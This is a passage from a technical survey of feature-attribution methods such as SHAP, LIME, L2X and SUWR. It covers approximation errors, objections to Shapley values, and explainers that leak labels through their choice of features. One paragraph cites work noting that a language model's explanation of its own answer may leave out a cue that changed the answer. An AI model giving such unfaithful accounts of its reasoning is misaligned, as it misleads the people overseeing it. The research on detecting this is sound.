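An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset S of the features. Four features have 16 subsets, but 30 features have more than a billion, and each v(S) is itself an average over the reference data. Almost everyone who uses SHAP therefore uses an approximation.

The oldest shortcut is to draw random orders of the features, add the features one at a time in each order, and record how the output changes. According to *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024), this takes md + 1 queries for m orders and d features, or 361 queries for 12 orders of 30 features. The estimates are right on average, but halving the random error takes about four times as many orders.

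KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method from the original SHAP paper, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It draws subsets of features, estimates v for each, and fits a linear function of the ones and zeros. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are Shapley values if there is no complexity penalty and a subset with s of the M features present has the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

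where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With the applicant's four features, a subset of one or three features has a weight of 0.25, and a subset of two has 0.125. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the instance. KernelSHAP gives a copy that keeps only one of the applicant's four values as much weight as a copy that changes only one, so its results are not local in LIME's sense. They concern one applicant, but they rest on comparisons with the whole customer base.

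The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets, so the software forces the fitted function to equal the average prediction for the empty subset and f(x) for the full one. The attributions therefore add up correctly even when a small sample of subsets makes the individual numbers wrong, so a user cannot detect sampling error by checking the sum. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer queries than sampling random feature orders for similar accuracy.

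Another error in KernelSHAP does not shrink with more queries. The original paper defines SHAP values with the observational value function, but KernelSHAP fills in absent features as if they were independent of the known ones. Kumar and colleagues list several methods with the same mismatch between definition and computation. In the two-coin example, SHAP's definition gives (0.3, 0.2), while KernelSHAP converges on (0.5, 0). That answer is correct for someone who wants the interventional values, apart from the error from using limited reference data.

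TreeSHAP works on decision trees and on models that add up many trees, such as random forests. It uses the tree's structure instead of sampling, so it is fast and free of random noise. At a split on a known feature, it follows the instance's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. This method only roughly estimates the observational value function because, as Kumar and colleagues note, the trees hold no information about features they do not use.

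TreeSHAP's result can depend on how the tree is built. Suppose a tree computes f = x₁ with a single split on x₁. With only x₂ known, TreeSHAP weights both branches equally, gets 0.5, and returns (0.5, 0). A second tree that splits first on x₂ and then on x₁ in each branch agrees with the first on every input. But with x₂ = 1 known, TreeSHAP follows the branch where 90% of the training rows have x₁ = 1, gets 0.9, and returns (0.3, 0.2). Random forests can easily grow trees of the second kind, because each split considers only a random subset of the features. Another version, interventional TreeSHAP, runs the reference data through the trees and returns (0.5, 0) for both. Its only error comes from the choice of reference data.

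Estimating observational values properly requires a second model of how the features depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues point out that d features involve 2ᵈ different distributions. Chen and colleagues assumed that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives exact formulas for linear models. Other researchers have used smoothed versions of the training data or trained a neural network to fill in absent features. If this second model is wrong about how income relates to debt, the attributions will also be wrong, and querying the bank's model more times won't correct them.

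Learned explainers avoid most of the computation at explanation time. A developer trains a network once to map an instance to its attributions, and each new explanation then takes a single pass through that network. FastSHAP trains the network to minimize KernelSHAP's regression error, so the developer doesn't need precomputed Shapley values as training examples. The methods that Monteiro Paes and colleagues studied instead learn from noisy explanations, each computed from 12 random feature orders.

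A learned explainer can fail on particular inputs without any sign that it has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that a language model classed as negative. A high-quality explanation highlighted the phrase "not amazing", but the learned explainer missed it and highlighted "Better than" instead. More queries to the model would not help, because the learned explainer does not make any. They propose predicting which inputs will get poor explanations. One of their two warning signs is disagreement among several explainers trained with different random seeds. Flagged inputs get a blend of the learned explanation and a freshly sampled one, and the user decides what share of inputs should keep the learned explanation alone, which takes less computation.

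### Exact values and the objections to them

Kumar and colleagues' remaining objections concern exact Shapley values, so better algorithms would not answer them. One is that observational attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model returns 1 if two independent fair coins, A and B, both show 1, and returns 0 otherwise. The average prediction is 0.25, so when both coins show 1, they split the remaining 0.75 equally and get 0.375 each. Now add a third feature, C, an exact copy of B. By the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive, A rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each. The predictions have not changed, but A now appears to matter two and a half times as much as B. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking copy of it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures for B, depending on whether they included C.

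Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, quoting game theorists who call it mathematically convenient but less innocuous than the other axioms, since adding two games together has little meaning in itself. Dropping the axiom would not change the Shapley values, however. In 1985 the mathematician Peyton Young derived the same formula using consistency instead, and Lundberg and Lee build on his result.

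The stronger part of this objection concerns models that do not add up their features. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature then gets the same share. For f = x₁x₂x₃ and x = (10, 1, 0.1), each gets one third. Equal shares are defensible in that moving any single feature to its average would bring the output to zero. But they don't show how small changes affect the output. Adding 0.1 to x₃ doubles it, while adding 0.1 to x₁ raises it by 1%.

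A positive attribution also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. In another of their examples, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 1 the output is at its maximum of 2, and the average output is 0, so the attribution is +2. Someone who wants a higher output might therefore try increasing x, but that would lower the output.

Kumar and colleagues also draw on research showing that when people explain things to each other, they usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP explains why the output is f(x) rather than the average, which may not match any real case. The refused applicant would probably want to know why she scored 0.62 rather than below the bank's limit of 0.40, but her attributions explain the difference between 0.62 and the average of 0.20. The paper also cites a study by Kaur and colleagues, in which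 many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use, and an experiment by Weerts and colleagues, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

The reply from Chen and colleagues addresses the choice of value function but leaves these other points largely unanswered. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose that anyone who publishes attributions should also report the value function and reference data behind them. Readers could then see what the attributions measure, but this would not make the attributions suitable for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

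Later critics compared Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

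A small example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose f is 1 if x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0, and 0 otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the instance (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees the output by itself and x₂ = 1 guarantees nothing, so x₂ is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley value of x₂ is −0.125, because learning x₂ = 1 before x₁ lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. The model does use x₂ on other inputs, so this value is not an error by SHAP's own standard. But a reader who takes a nonzero attribution to mean that this prediction needed x₂ would be mistaken. The proofs show that such functions exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common they are.

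### Do SHAP and LIME recover effects in the data?

Many researchers use SHAP to learn about the world rather than the model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about real relationships, for example by saying that a feature makes customers more likely to leave. The figure was 16.1% in the leading journals. Even observational SHAP doesn't by itself justify that interpretation, because it divides the model's output without using the true outcomes.

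Wang and colleagues then tested how often the reading would be right. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each, varying the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of squared terms and interactions. Because they had written the rule that generated each outcome, they knew the true effects. They trained the best model they could find for each dataset, explained it with SHAP and LIME, and scored the explanations on direction alignment and strength alignment. Direction alignment measures whether the explainer and the true rule agree on which way the outcome moves when one feature changes. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the trained model and in the true rule.

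On average both explainers did well, and SHAP was better than LIME at direction. But for some datasets SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, and so did LIME's direction alignment, which is close to guessing. A researcher with a single real dataset has no true rule to compare the explanations with, so they cannot easily tell whether theirs is one of these datasets.

The strength test favors the explainers because Wang and colleagues measured true importance by applying SHAP or LIME to the true rule itself. A perfect score means that the explainer ranks features the same way for the trained model and the true rule. It does not show that the ranking is correct, so the objections to exact Shapley values remain even where alignment is high.

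More accurate models had better explanations. An extra five percentage points of accuracy was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1. But accuracy alone did not guarantee good explanations. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues collected ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of each other. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

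Correlation between features caused the most problems, as the two-coin example would suggest. Suppose the true outcome is x₁, and the coins agree 99% of the time. A model that copies x₂ is right 99% of the time, and interventional SHAP correctly attributes its predictions entirely to x₂. This attribution describes the model perfectly, but it would be false to conclude that x₂ determines the outcome.

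Averaging SHAP over the ten models improved its direction alignment, and averaging LIME over several random seeds improved both scores, though bad cases remained. Comparing the models was more useful as a warning of unreliable rankings. When equally accurate models had similar SHAP rankings, those rankings also tended to match the true rule, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets (0.70 for LIME). How often the models made the same predictions was barely correlated with strength alignment (0.09 for SHAP). Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses about the data and testing them by other means.

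## Four meanings of not using the instance

SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, even when the individual attributions are wrong because the explainer made too few queries. Their agreement with the prediction is therefore weak evidence that they are correct. This is the reasoning behind the independence requirement, under which an explainer may not derive an explanation from the instance it explains.

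### The argument for independence

The case for the requirement has three steps:

1. An explanation should report something about the model beyond the prediction itself.
2. A procedure that sees the instance x and the prediction f(x) can always produce output that fits f(x).
3. So fit at x is no evidence that the explanation is right.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) makes the first step precise. Anyone who knows that the refused loan applicant scored 0.62 can rule out every model that would give her a different score. The paper calls an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one of the remaining models. It finds that this idea appears throughout the literature but is rarely discussed openly. The usual quality criteria don't cover it either, since a trivial explanation can be perfectly faithful and stable.

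The second step is a practical problem for anyone who trains an explainer. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained an explainer to pick words from a text so that a second, simpler model, the "layperson", could recover a classifier's decision from those words alone. The explainer received both the text and the decision, so the two models could have learned a code in which "the" meant a positive review and "of" a negative one. The messages would then have conveyed the decision but not the reasons for it. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins banned very common words from the messages. They also withheld the decision from the explainer for much of the training, and by the end it received the decision only 20% of the time.

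Language models that explain their own answers raise the same difficulty. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model computes its explanation in a further step that starts from the finished answer, so it may put together a plausible story from the answer alone. If an experimenter knows that a cue changed the answer, but the explanation leaves the cue out, the transcript does not show whether the explanation step ignored the cue or used it without mentioning it.

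### An explainer that knows nothing about the model

The simplest procedure that fits every prediction is the equal split, which gave the refused applicant +0.105 for each of her four features. In general, with d features:

φᵢ = (f(x) − average prediction) / d

Splitting the difference between the score and the average equally among the features satisfies local accuracy for any model and any instance. But suppose one bank's model uses only missed payments and another's uses only income, and both return 0.62 for the applicant and 0.20 on average. The equal split gives the same explanation for both models, and a reader who knows the score and the average could write it without access to either.

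Game theorists call this rule the equal division solution. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null player neutrality in TU-games*, note that, like the Shapley value, it satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity). It fails only one of Shapley's conditions, the dummy condition, under which a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Nobody can check that condition from x and f(x) alone, because it concerns what the model returns when some features are missing.

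Gonçalves-Dosantos and his co-authors also study mixtures of the Shapley value and the equal split, and the contributions in every mixture add up to the correct total. An even mixture would give the applicant +0.18 for missed payments, +0.12 for debt, +0.08 for income and +0.04 for years in the job. The total is still 0.42, but her years in the job now raise her score instead of lowering it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring how a model behaves from even genuine SHAP values, which are linear and add up, can be no better than random guessing.

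SHAP can reduce to the equal split. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) examine the observational version, computed directly from the training data. To find the value of a set of known features, it averages the predictions for all rows that match x exactly on those features. Suppose x is itself a row in the data and no other row shares any of its values, which is common with finely measured quantities. Once any one feature is known, the only matching row is x, and the average is f(x). The first feature to become known therefore gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average prediction. Each feature comes first in the same number of orders, so averaging over all orders gives them equal shares.

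In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, a function of two features, x and y, returns y². Both features are 5 in the instance, so its prediction is 25. Nearly all the other data have predictions of 1 or 4, in equal numbers, so the average prediction is about 2.5. Each feature gets half of the difference, about 22.5, even though the function doesn't depend on x. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. They report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten attributions identical.

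The usual remedy is to average over similar rows instead of exact matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting a row as similar if it lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of x on each known feature, but found no clear way to choose the distance. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that the estimates can still be inaccurate when many features are known. Removing x from the data doesn't solve the problem by itself, because exact matching would then often find no rows.

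Including x in the reference data affects interventional SHAP much less. The method averages over reference rows, and a row identical to x contributes zero to every feature's attribution. If x is one of n rows, each attribution is (n − 1)/n of what it would be without x. If n is 100, the applicant's +0.25 becomes +0.2475, and the ranking of her features stays the same.

### How far the argument reaches

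The equal split shows that agreement with f(x) proves nothing, but other checks made at x can still be useful. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) measures faithfulness by choosing many sets of features, all of the same size, resetting each set in x to a baseline, and correlating the sum of the set's attributions with the change in the model's output. The equal split assigns the same total, 0.21, to every pair of the applicant's features. Because these totals don't vary, they can't correlate with the changes in output, so the check detects the equal split even though every query is an altered copy of x.

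The argument therefore rules out only f(x) as evidence, and LIME and SHAP use many other model outputs. A weaker form of the worry remains when an explainer and a faithfulness score both reset features to the same baseline, because a high score may then mean only that the explainer summarised those particular queries well.

### The instance as question and as evidence

The main objection to the independence requirement is that an explanation must depend on x to be local. Günther et al. themselves write that an explanation must be "grounded in the decision function and the data point".

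The instance x can enter an explanation in two ways, as part of the question and as evidence for the answer. When an applicant asks about her own score, her application has to be part of the question, but the evidence could come from other people's applications. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) uses a related distinction from the philosophy of science, between the explanandum (what someone wants explained) and the explanans (what explains it), and attributes much confusion in the field to leaving the explanandum unclear. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) separates the question from the evidence in its notation. It writes an explanation as φ(z, X, f(X)), where z is the point of interest, X is a dataset used to generate the explanation, and f(X) is the model's output on that dataset. The instance is always z, and it serves as evidence only if it also appears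 in X.

A partial dependence curve uses the instance to choose which point to read, but not as evidence for drawing the curve. To draw one for missed payments, the bank sets every past customer's missed payments to zero, leaves their other values alone, and averages the model's scores. It then repeats this for one missed payment, two, three and so on. In an invented example, the curve is at 0.36 for three missed payments and averages 0.20 over all customers. The applicant, who missed three, gets a local answer of +0.16, and someone with no missed payments gets a different one from the same curve.

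If missed payments count for more in people who also have large debts, the curve averages that difference away, so the applicant's readings from four such curves may not add up to her score. But because the curves were drawn without her, a close match is evidence for them, as when her readings predict a score of 0.60 and the model returns 0.62. SHAP's exact agreement is not evidence for its explanation, because SHAP uses her score to compute its values.

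Bhatt and his colleagues take a middle course. They use the instance to find its nearest neighbours, then combine the neighbours' Shapley values to explain it. They compare this to the way doctors reason from similar past cases.

The separation doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose the bank's model behaves oddly only for incomes between 31,900 and 32,100. An explainer that never queries the model near this applicant would probably miss the reason for her refusal. Evidence from other cases is a good guide to hers only if the model treats her much as it treats other people.

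### The four definitions

The demand not to use the instance can mean any of the following:

- Global: the explanation is the same for every x, so E(f, x) reduces to E(f).
- Fixed in advance: someone builds an explanatory rule from the model and a dataset that does not contain x, and then applies the rule to x without querying the model again.
- No leakage: the choice of which features to show depends only on the values of the features shown.
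- Separate test: someone checks the explanation on data that played no part in building it.

Without the ban on further queries, every explainer would qualify as "fixed in advance", because code such as LIME's existed long before the applicant applied for her loan. The ban also covers the query that returns f(x), so it excludes the equal split.

The definition of no leakage comes from Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*. It applies to selectors, procedures that pick the features to be shown for each instance. If h is the selection, the condition is

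p(h | shown values) = p(h | shown values, hidden values, label)

so changing a hidden value or the label must leave the probability of the selection unchanged.

A selector can easily break this rule, even for a classifier that just returns "yes" if A = 1 or B = 1. For the instance A = 1, B = 0, an explainer can show just A = 1. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) calls such an explanation sufficient, because every instance that contains it gets the same classification. Now suppose the explainer shows A = 1 whenever it can, and B = 1 only when A = 0. Both explanations are sufficient, but a reader who sees B = 1 can infer that A = 0, which the explainer never showed. The explainer can avoid this by always checking and showing A first, then going on to B only if A = 0. It still uses the instance to decide what to show, but its decision never depends on anything it hides.

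For the separate test, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) computes explanations on training data only, turns them into a predictor, and measures how well it reproduces the model's outputs on held-out data. Selbæk and Hammer stress that this keeps the evaluation from being circular. Subhash and colleagues observe that people often assume an explanation of one input also holds for similar inputs. Disproving that assumption requires data beyond f(x).

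### Which methods meet which meaning

| Procedure | Global | Fixed in advance | No leakage | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence curve | Yes | Yes, if x was not in the data | Yes, if everyone sees the same curves | Possible directly |
| LIME | No | No | Only if it lists every feature | Possible, since the surrogate can predict other outputs |
| SHAP, x in the reference data | No | No | Only if it lists every feature | Possible after conversion into curves |
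| SHAP, x left out | No | No | Only if it lists every feature | Possible after conversion into curves |
| Trained selector | No | Yes, if x was not in the training data | Not in general | Possible, but leakage can survive it |

The two SHAP rows are identical, so leaving x out of the reference data does not make SHAP independent of x under any of the four meanings. SHAP still queries the model on altered copies of the applicant's data after she has applied. Leaving her out removes a small distortion from interventional SHAP. It also keeps observational SHAP from collapsing into the equal split, provided it averages over similar rows.

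Tabular LIME comes closer to being fixed in advance than the table suggests. The instance matters only through the ranges its values fall into, so four columns with four ranges each give 256 kinds of applicant. If the bank left the instance out of the 5,000 samples, it could compute all 256 explanations before anyone applied and then look them up. This wouldn't work for text or images, where LIME makes its copies by deleting parts of the instance.

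Most users see only the top few features on a LIME or SHAP list. The explainer picks them by comparing all the features, including the ones it leaves out, so the choice can reveal information about hidden values. Someone who sees the full list already sees every value, so the list can't leak any hidden ones.

Oosterhuis and his co-authors recount an example from earlier work in which a trained selector passed only one pixel of each digit image to a second model. The second model, trained jointly with the selector, still identified the digits with optimal accuracy, because the selector had learned to encode the digit in its choice of pixel. The selector inferred the digit from the image without being given the answer, so hiding f(x) from an explainer does not stop it from restating a prediction.

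### Whether one meaning implies another

Global is the strongest of the three meanings that restrict how an explanation is produced. An explanation that is the same for everyone cannot depend on hidden values, so it has no leakage. It is also fixed in advance, provided x was not among the data used to build it. An explainer can have either property without being global. A trained selector can be fixed in advance but gives different people different explanations, and the explainer that always shows A first has no leakage but shows B to only some readers.

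A method can be fixed in advance and still leak, as the one-pixel selector does. A full SHAP list doesn't leak, because it hides no features, but it isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on new queries about x.

The separate test neither implies the other three meanings nor follows from them, because it concerns what someone does with an explanation after it exists. A partial dependence curve satisfies the other three but can still describe a model badly, and only a test will reveal this. LIME and SHAP explanations can also undergo the test, although both methods use x freely. Passing it does not rule out leakage, because a code that two models learned on old images may work just as well on new ones.

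Of the four meanings, the three-step argument most directly supports the separate test. Its conclusion is that fit at x is no evidence, and the natural response is to look for evidence elsewhere, which does not require banning x from the explainer. Selbæk and Hammer's results suggest that this can work. As a control, they converted the model's bare predictions into curves the same way they convert SHAP and LIME output, and these curves scored below every explanation method. However, a list of SHAP values describes one instance, so Selbæk and Hammer have to pool the lists for many instances to predict anything. A good score therefore supports the pooled curves, and only indirectly the list that one applicant receives.

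### The requirement in print

No author appears to have stated the independence requirement in its general form, only narrower versions of it. Li and Ting (2025) come closest in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. Their definition requires the explanatory model to be built directly from an unmodified dataset and treats the instance as a separate draw from the same distribution. They reject LIME and the common sampling version of SHAP by this standard.

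Li and Ting's definition resembles "fixed in advance", but they are mainly concerned about artificial inputs, on which the model's behaviour may be irrelevant. A method can therefore satisfy one definition without satisfying the other. A partial dependence curve can be fixed in advance, yet it fails Li and Ting's definition because it overwrites values in the dataset. Their own method satisfies their definition but is not fixed in advance, because it needs the predicted class of x.

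*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* comes close in another way, by assuming that the mechanism for selecting explanations is part of the explanation formalism and does not depend on particular instances. The explanations themselves, such as A = 1, are still pieces of the instance.

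## Explanations that leak the label or hidden features

An explainer leaks when its choice of features reveals information that the values of those features do not. Suppose a bank's explainer shows "years in the job" to loan applicants who the model predicts will default, and income to everyone else. The number of years may be useless for predicting default, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell what the model predicted from which feature is shown.

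### One pixel per digit

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues studied explainers built from two neural networks. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few features. A predictor receives only those features, with the rest masked, and predicts the label. Two popular methods of this type, L2X and INVASE, train both networks together. They reward accurate predictions and limit or penalise the number of features so that, ideally, the selector keeps only the important ones. Like the learned versions of SHAP, these methods are attractive because they are fast.

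Researchers trained L2X on 28 × 28 images of digits, and its selector encoded each digit in the position of the one pixel it chose. One position might stand for a 3 and another for a 7. L2X's predictor predicted the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all 784 pixels.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards this. Suppose that the input fully determines the label and that there are no more classes than features. The selector can then work out the class and show a different feature for each one, so the predictor can identify the class from which feature it receives. This gives perfect accuracy with one feature per instance. The objective penalizes every extra feature, so any solution that shows more is worse. An empty selection can also encode a class, which is why the proof specifies "at most one" feature. With the bank's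 four fields and two classes, the lowest-penalty code would show nothing for people who will repay and one arbitrary field for people who will default.

The argument extends to uncertain labels. With 784 pixels there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible selections, and each can encode a different set of class probabilities. However, the proof describes the best solution to the objective, which training may not reach. On the digits, INVASE optimised poorly and selected similar pixels for every digit.

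To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator network, EVAL-X, on inputs with each feature hidden at random half the time. Random masks contain no code, so EVAL-X has to learn how the feature values predict the label. They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor is trained on random masks in the same way and so cannot learn a code from the selector's masks.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
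|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so L2X's pixels are almost useless for identifying the digit without the code. Two radiologists also compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08. This shows that its regions look sensible to a specialist, but it doesn't test whether the selection leaks.

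An explainer can also omit an important feature, which is harder to spot when every feature it shows is relevant. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain and abnormal troponin, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death. If troponin is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer that shows the scan for one patient and the X-ray for the other can omit troponin, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. A doctor reading these explanations would conclude that troponin had no influence, although it determined which image was relevant. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature, and prove that joint training favors explanations that omit such features. In their synthetic data, a control flow feature mattered for every instance, but L2X selected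 it only 24% to 62% of the time and INVASE 38% to 47%.

### The condition on selections

Oosterhuis and colleagues turned these observations into definitions. Write x_S for the values shown, x_H for the values hidden, y for the label and h for the selection. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, h)

and no feature leakage if

p(x_H | x_S) = p(x_H | x_S, h)

In both lines, the left side is what someone could infer from the shown values if those values had been selected by chance. The right side is what they could infer if they also knew that this selector picked the values. If the two sides differ, the choice of which values to show is informative.

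The no-leakage condition follows from these definitions by Bayes' rule:

p(y | x_S, h) = p(y | x_S) · p(h | x_S, y) / p(h | x_S)

The selection leaves the odds on the label unchanged exactly when the last fraction equals 1, meaning the label doesn't affect how likely the selection was. The same holds for hidden values, with x_H in place of y. If the selector never receives the label, ruling out feature leakage also rules out label leakage, because any information the selector has about the label comes from the features.

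It is easy to show that a given selector violates the condition, because leakage is proved by a single pair of instances that agree on everything shown but have different probabilities of receiving that selection. Confirming that the selector meets the condition is hard, because it requires ruling out every such pair.

Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate leakage with two independent fair bits whose sum is the label. Their selector works as follows.

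| x₁ | x₂ | Label | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₂ = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Across the four equally likely two-bit inputs, the selector shows three of the eight values and hides the other 62.5%. Each input produces a different display, so a predictor trained alongside the selector can recover the label, and both bits, with 100% accuracy. Someone who saw x₁ = 1 by chance, rather than because the selector selected it, would consider labels 1 and 2 equally likely. Without leakage, perfect accuracy would require showing both bits every time, because the label is their sum.

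The first and third rows show the violation. Both inputs have x₁ = 1, but the selector always shows x₁ alone for (1, 1) and never does for (1, 0). Changing x₂, the hidden value, therefore changes the probability of that selection from 1 to 0.

### Choosing a feature before reading its value

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a remedy, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), which generalises the explainer that always checks A first and checks B only if A = 0. It starts with every feature masked. At each step, a network receives the values unmasked so far and outputs a probability of stopping. If the process continues, the network selects one or more further features to unmask. Unmasked features cannot be masked again. When the process stops, a predictor uses the unmasked values to produce the output, and those values are also the explanation.

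SUWR might first select missed payments for every loan applicant. For someone with none, it might stop there and predict repayment. For the applicant who missed three, it might select debt next and then stop. Her income could not have influenced any of these choices, because the network had no access to it. The proof that SUWR has no leakage uses this reasoning. Oosterhuis and colleagues also conjecture that, when every combination of feature values can occur, SUWR covers every possible leakage-free selector.

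The price is that the opening choice is blind. SUWR can learn which feature is the best one to start with, but it has to start the same way for everybody (or draw lots with the same odds). A short argument shows that no cleverer design avoids this. Suppose an explainer must show exactly one of two features, and every combination of their values can occur. Without leakage, the probability of showing x₁ is some function a(x₁), and the probability of showing x₂ is some function b(x₂). One of the two always appears, so

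a(x₁) + b(x₂) = 1 for every combination

Changing x₁ alone does not change b(x₂), so a(x₁) cannot change either, and both functions are constant. Oosterhuis and colleagues derive this for any number of features. A bank that wants to give each refused applicant a single main reason without leakage must therefore give them all the same reason or pick it at random. Banning leakage nearly rules out local explanations that use one feature, as does the global meaning of independence.

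Longer explanations can adapt to the instance after the first step, but SUWR cannot drop a selected feature that turns out to be uninformative. On one synthetic benchmark, 20% of the features it selected were irrelevant. It also calls the selection network at every step, which is slow for data with many features, so for images of clothing it unmasked patches of nine pixels at a time. Because SUWR makes its own predictions from partial inputs, a bank could not attach it directly to an existing model. The bank would have to replace the model, or train SUWR to imitate the model's outputs and then explain SUWR's predictions instead of the model's.

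SUWR can serve as a benchmark for other selectors. In one experiment, the inputs were ten bits, with all 1,024 combinations equally likely, and the label was the square of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉x₁₀. Because the full data distribution was known, Oosterhuis and colleagues could use linear programming to approximate the lowest error that any selector without leakage can reach for a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all had errors below this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, which is impossible without leakage because five pairs contribute to the label. SUWR's error stayed close to the limit and never fell below it.

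Leakage brought no such benefit on new data. In a benchmark with separate training and test sets, SUWR separated the two classes at least as well as the competing methods on all six tasks. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that the other methods overfitted, because a selector that can encode the label or hidden features in its selection has many more ways to memorise its training set.

### Scores that reward leakage and scores that detect it

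Researchers usually judge an explanation by how well someone can predict the label from it, and a leaking explanation does well on that measure. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, asked which scores can tell the difference. Let E_S be 1 if the explainer selects the set S, and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, for a share of cases greater than zero,

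y depends on E_S even when x_S is known

This amounts to label leakage as Oosterhuis and colleagues define it. Their definition does not cover hidden values that have no bearing on the label. In one example, an explainer shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour when it is not. Neither value is related to pneumonia, but a reader who knows the rule can diagnose every patient as accurately as the full record allows.

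Puli and colleagues say that a score weakly detects encoding if only non-encoding explanations can reach its maximum, and strongly detects it if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

They compare the scores on an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The explainer shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and always hides c, like the explainer that leaves out troponin. Someone who sees a = 1 but ignores how the explainer chose it expects the label to be 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c = 1) and 0.5 (if c = 0). Someone who knows the explainer's rule infers that c = 1 and expects the label to be 1 with probability 0.9.

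ROAR and FRESH, two established scores, test whether the features left out of an explanation still predict the label. When c = 1, this explainer leaves out b and c, which don't predict the label without a. The explainer therefore gets the best possible result on both scores, and Puli and colleagues conclude that neither score detects encoding even weakly.

EVAL-X does better. Its score is the average log-probability that it gives the true label, so values closer to zero are better. For the three coins, the definition gives the following results:

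- showing c and the coin it points to: −0.33
- showing only the coin that c points to, which leaks: 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44
- always showing a: −0.61
- always showing c: −0.69

An explanation that hides nothing relevant gets the best score, as weak detection requires. But the leaking explanation scores higher than both constant ones, and it scores highest if an explanation may contain only one feature. Most users want short explanations, so this weakness matters in practice.

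Puli and colleagues propose an alternative, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the information that the selection adds about the label once the shown values are known, so it is zero for explanations without leakage. For the leaking explanation above, that information is about 0.10, and with α = 20, as in their experiments, the score falls to about −2.5. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α gives the non-encoding one the higher score.

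They repeated the comparison on images made of four patches. Two patches each show an animal, and a coloured patch determines which animal supplies the label.

| What the explanation shows | Leaks | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coloured patch and the animal it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
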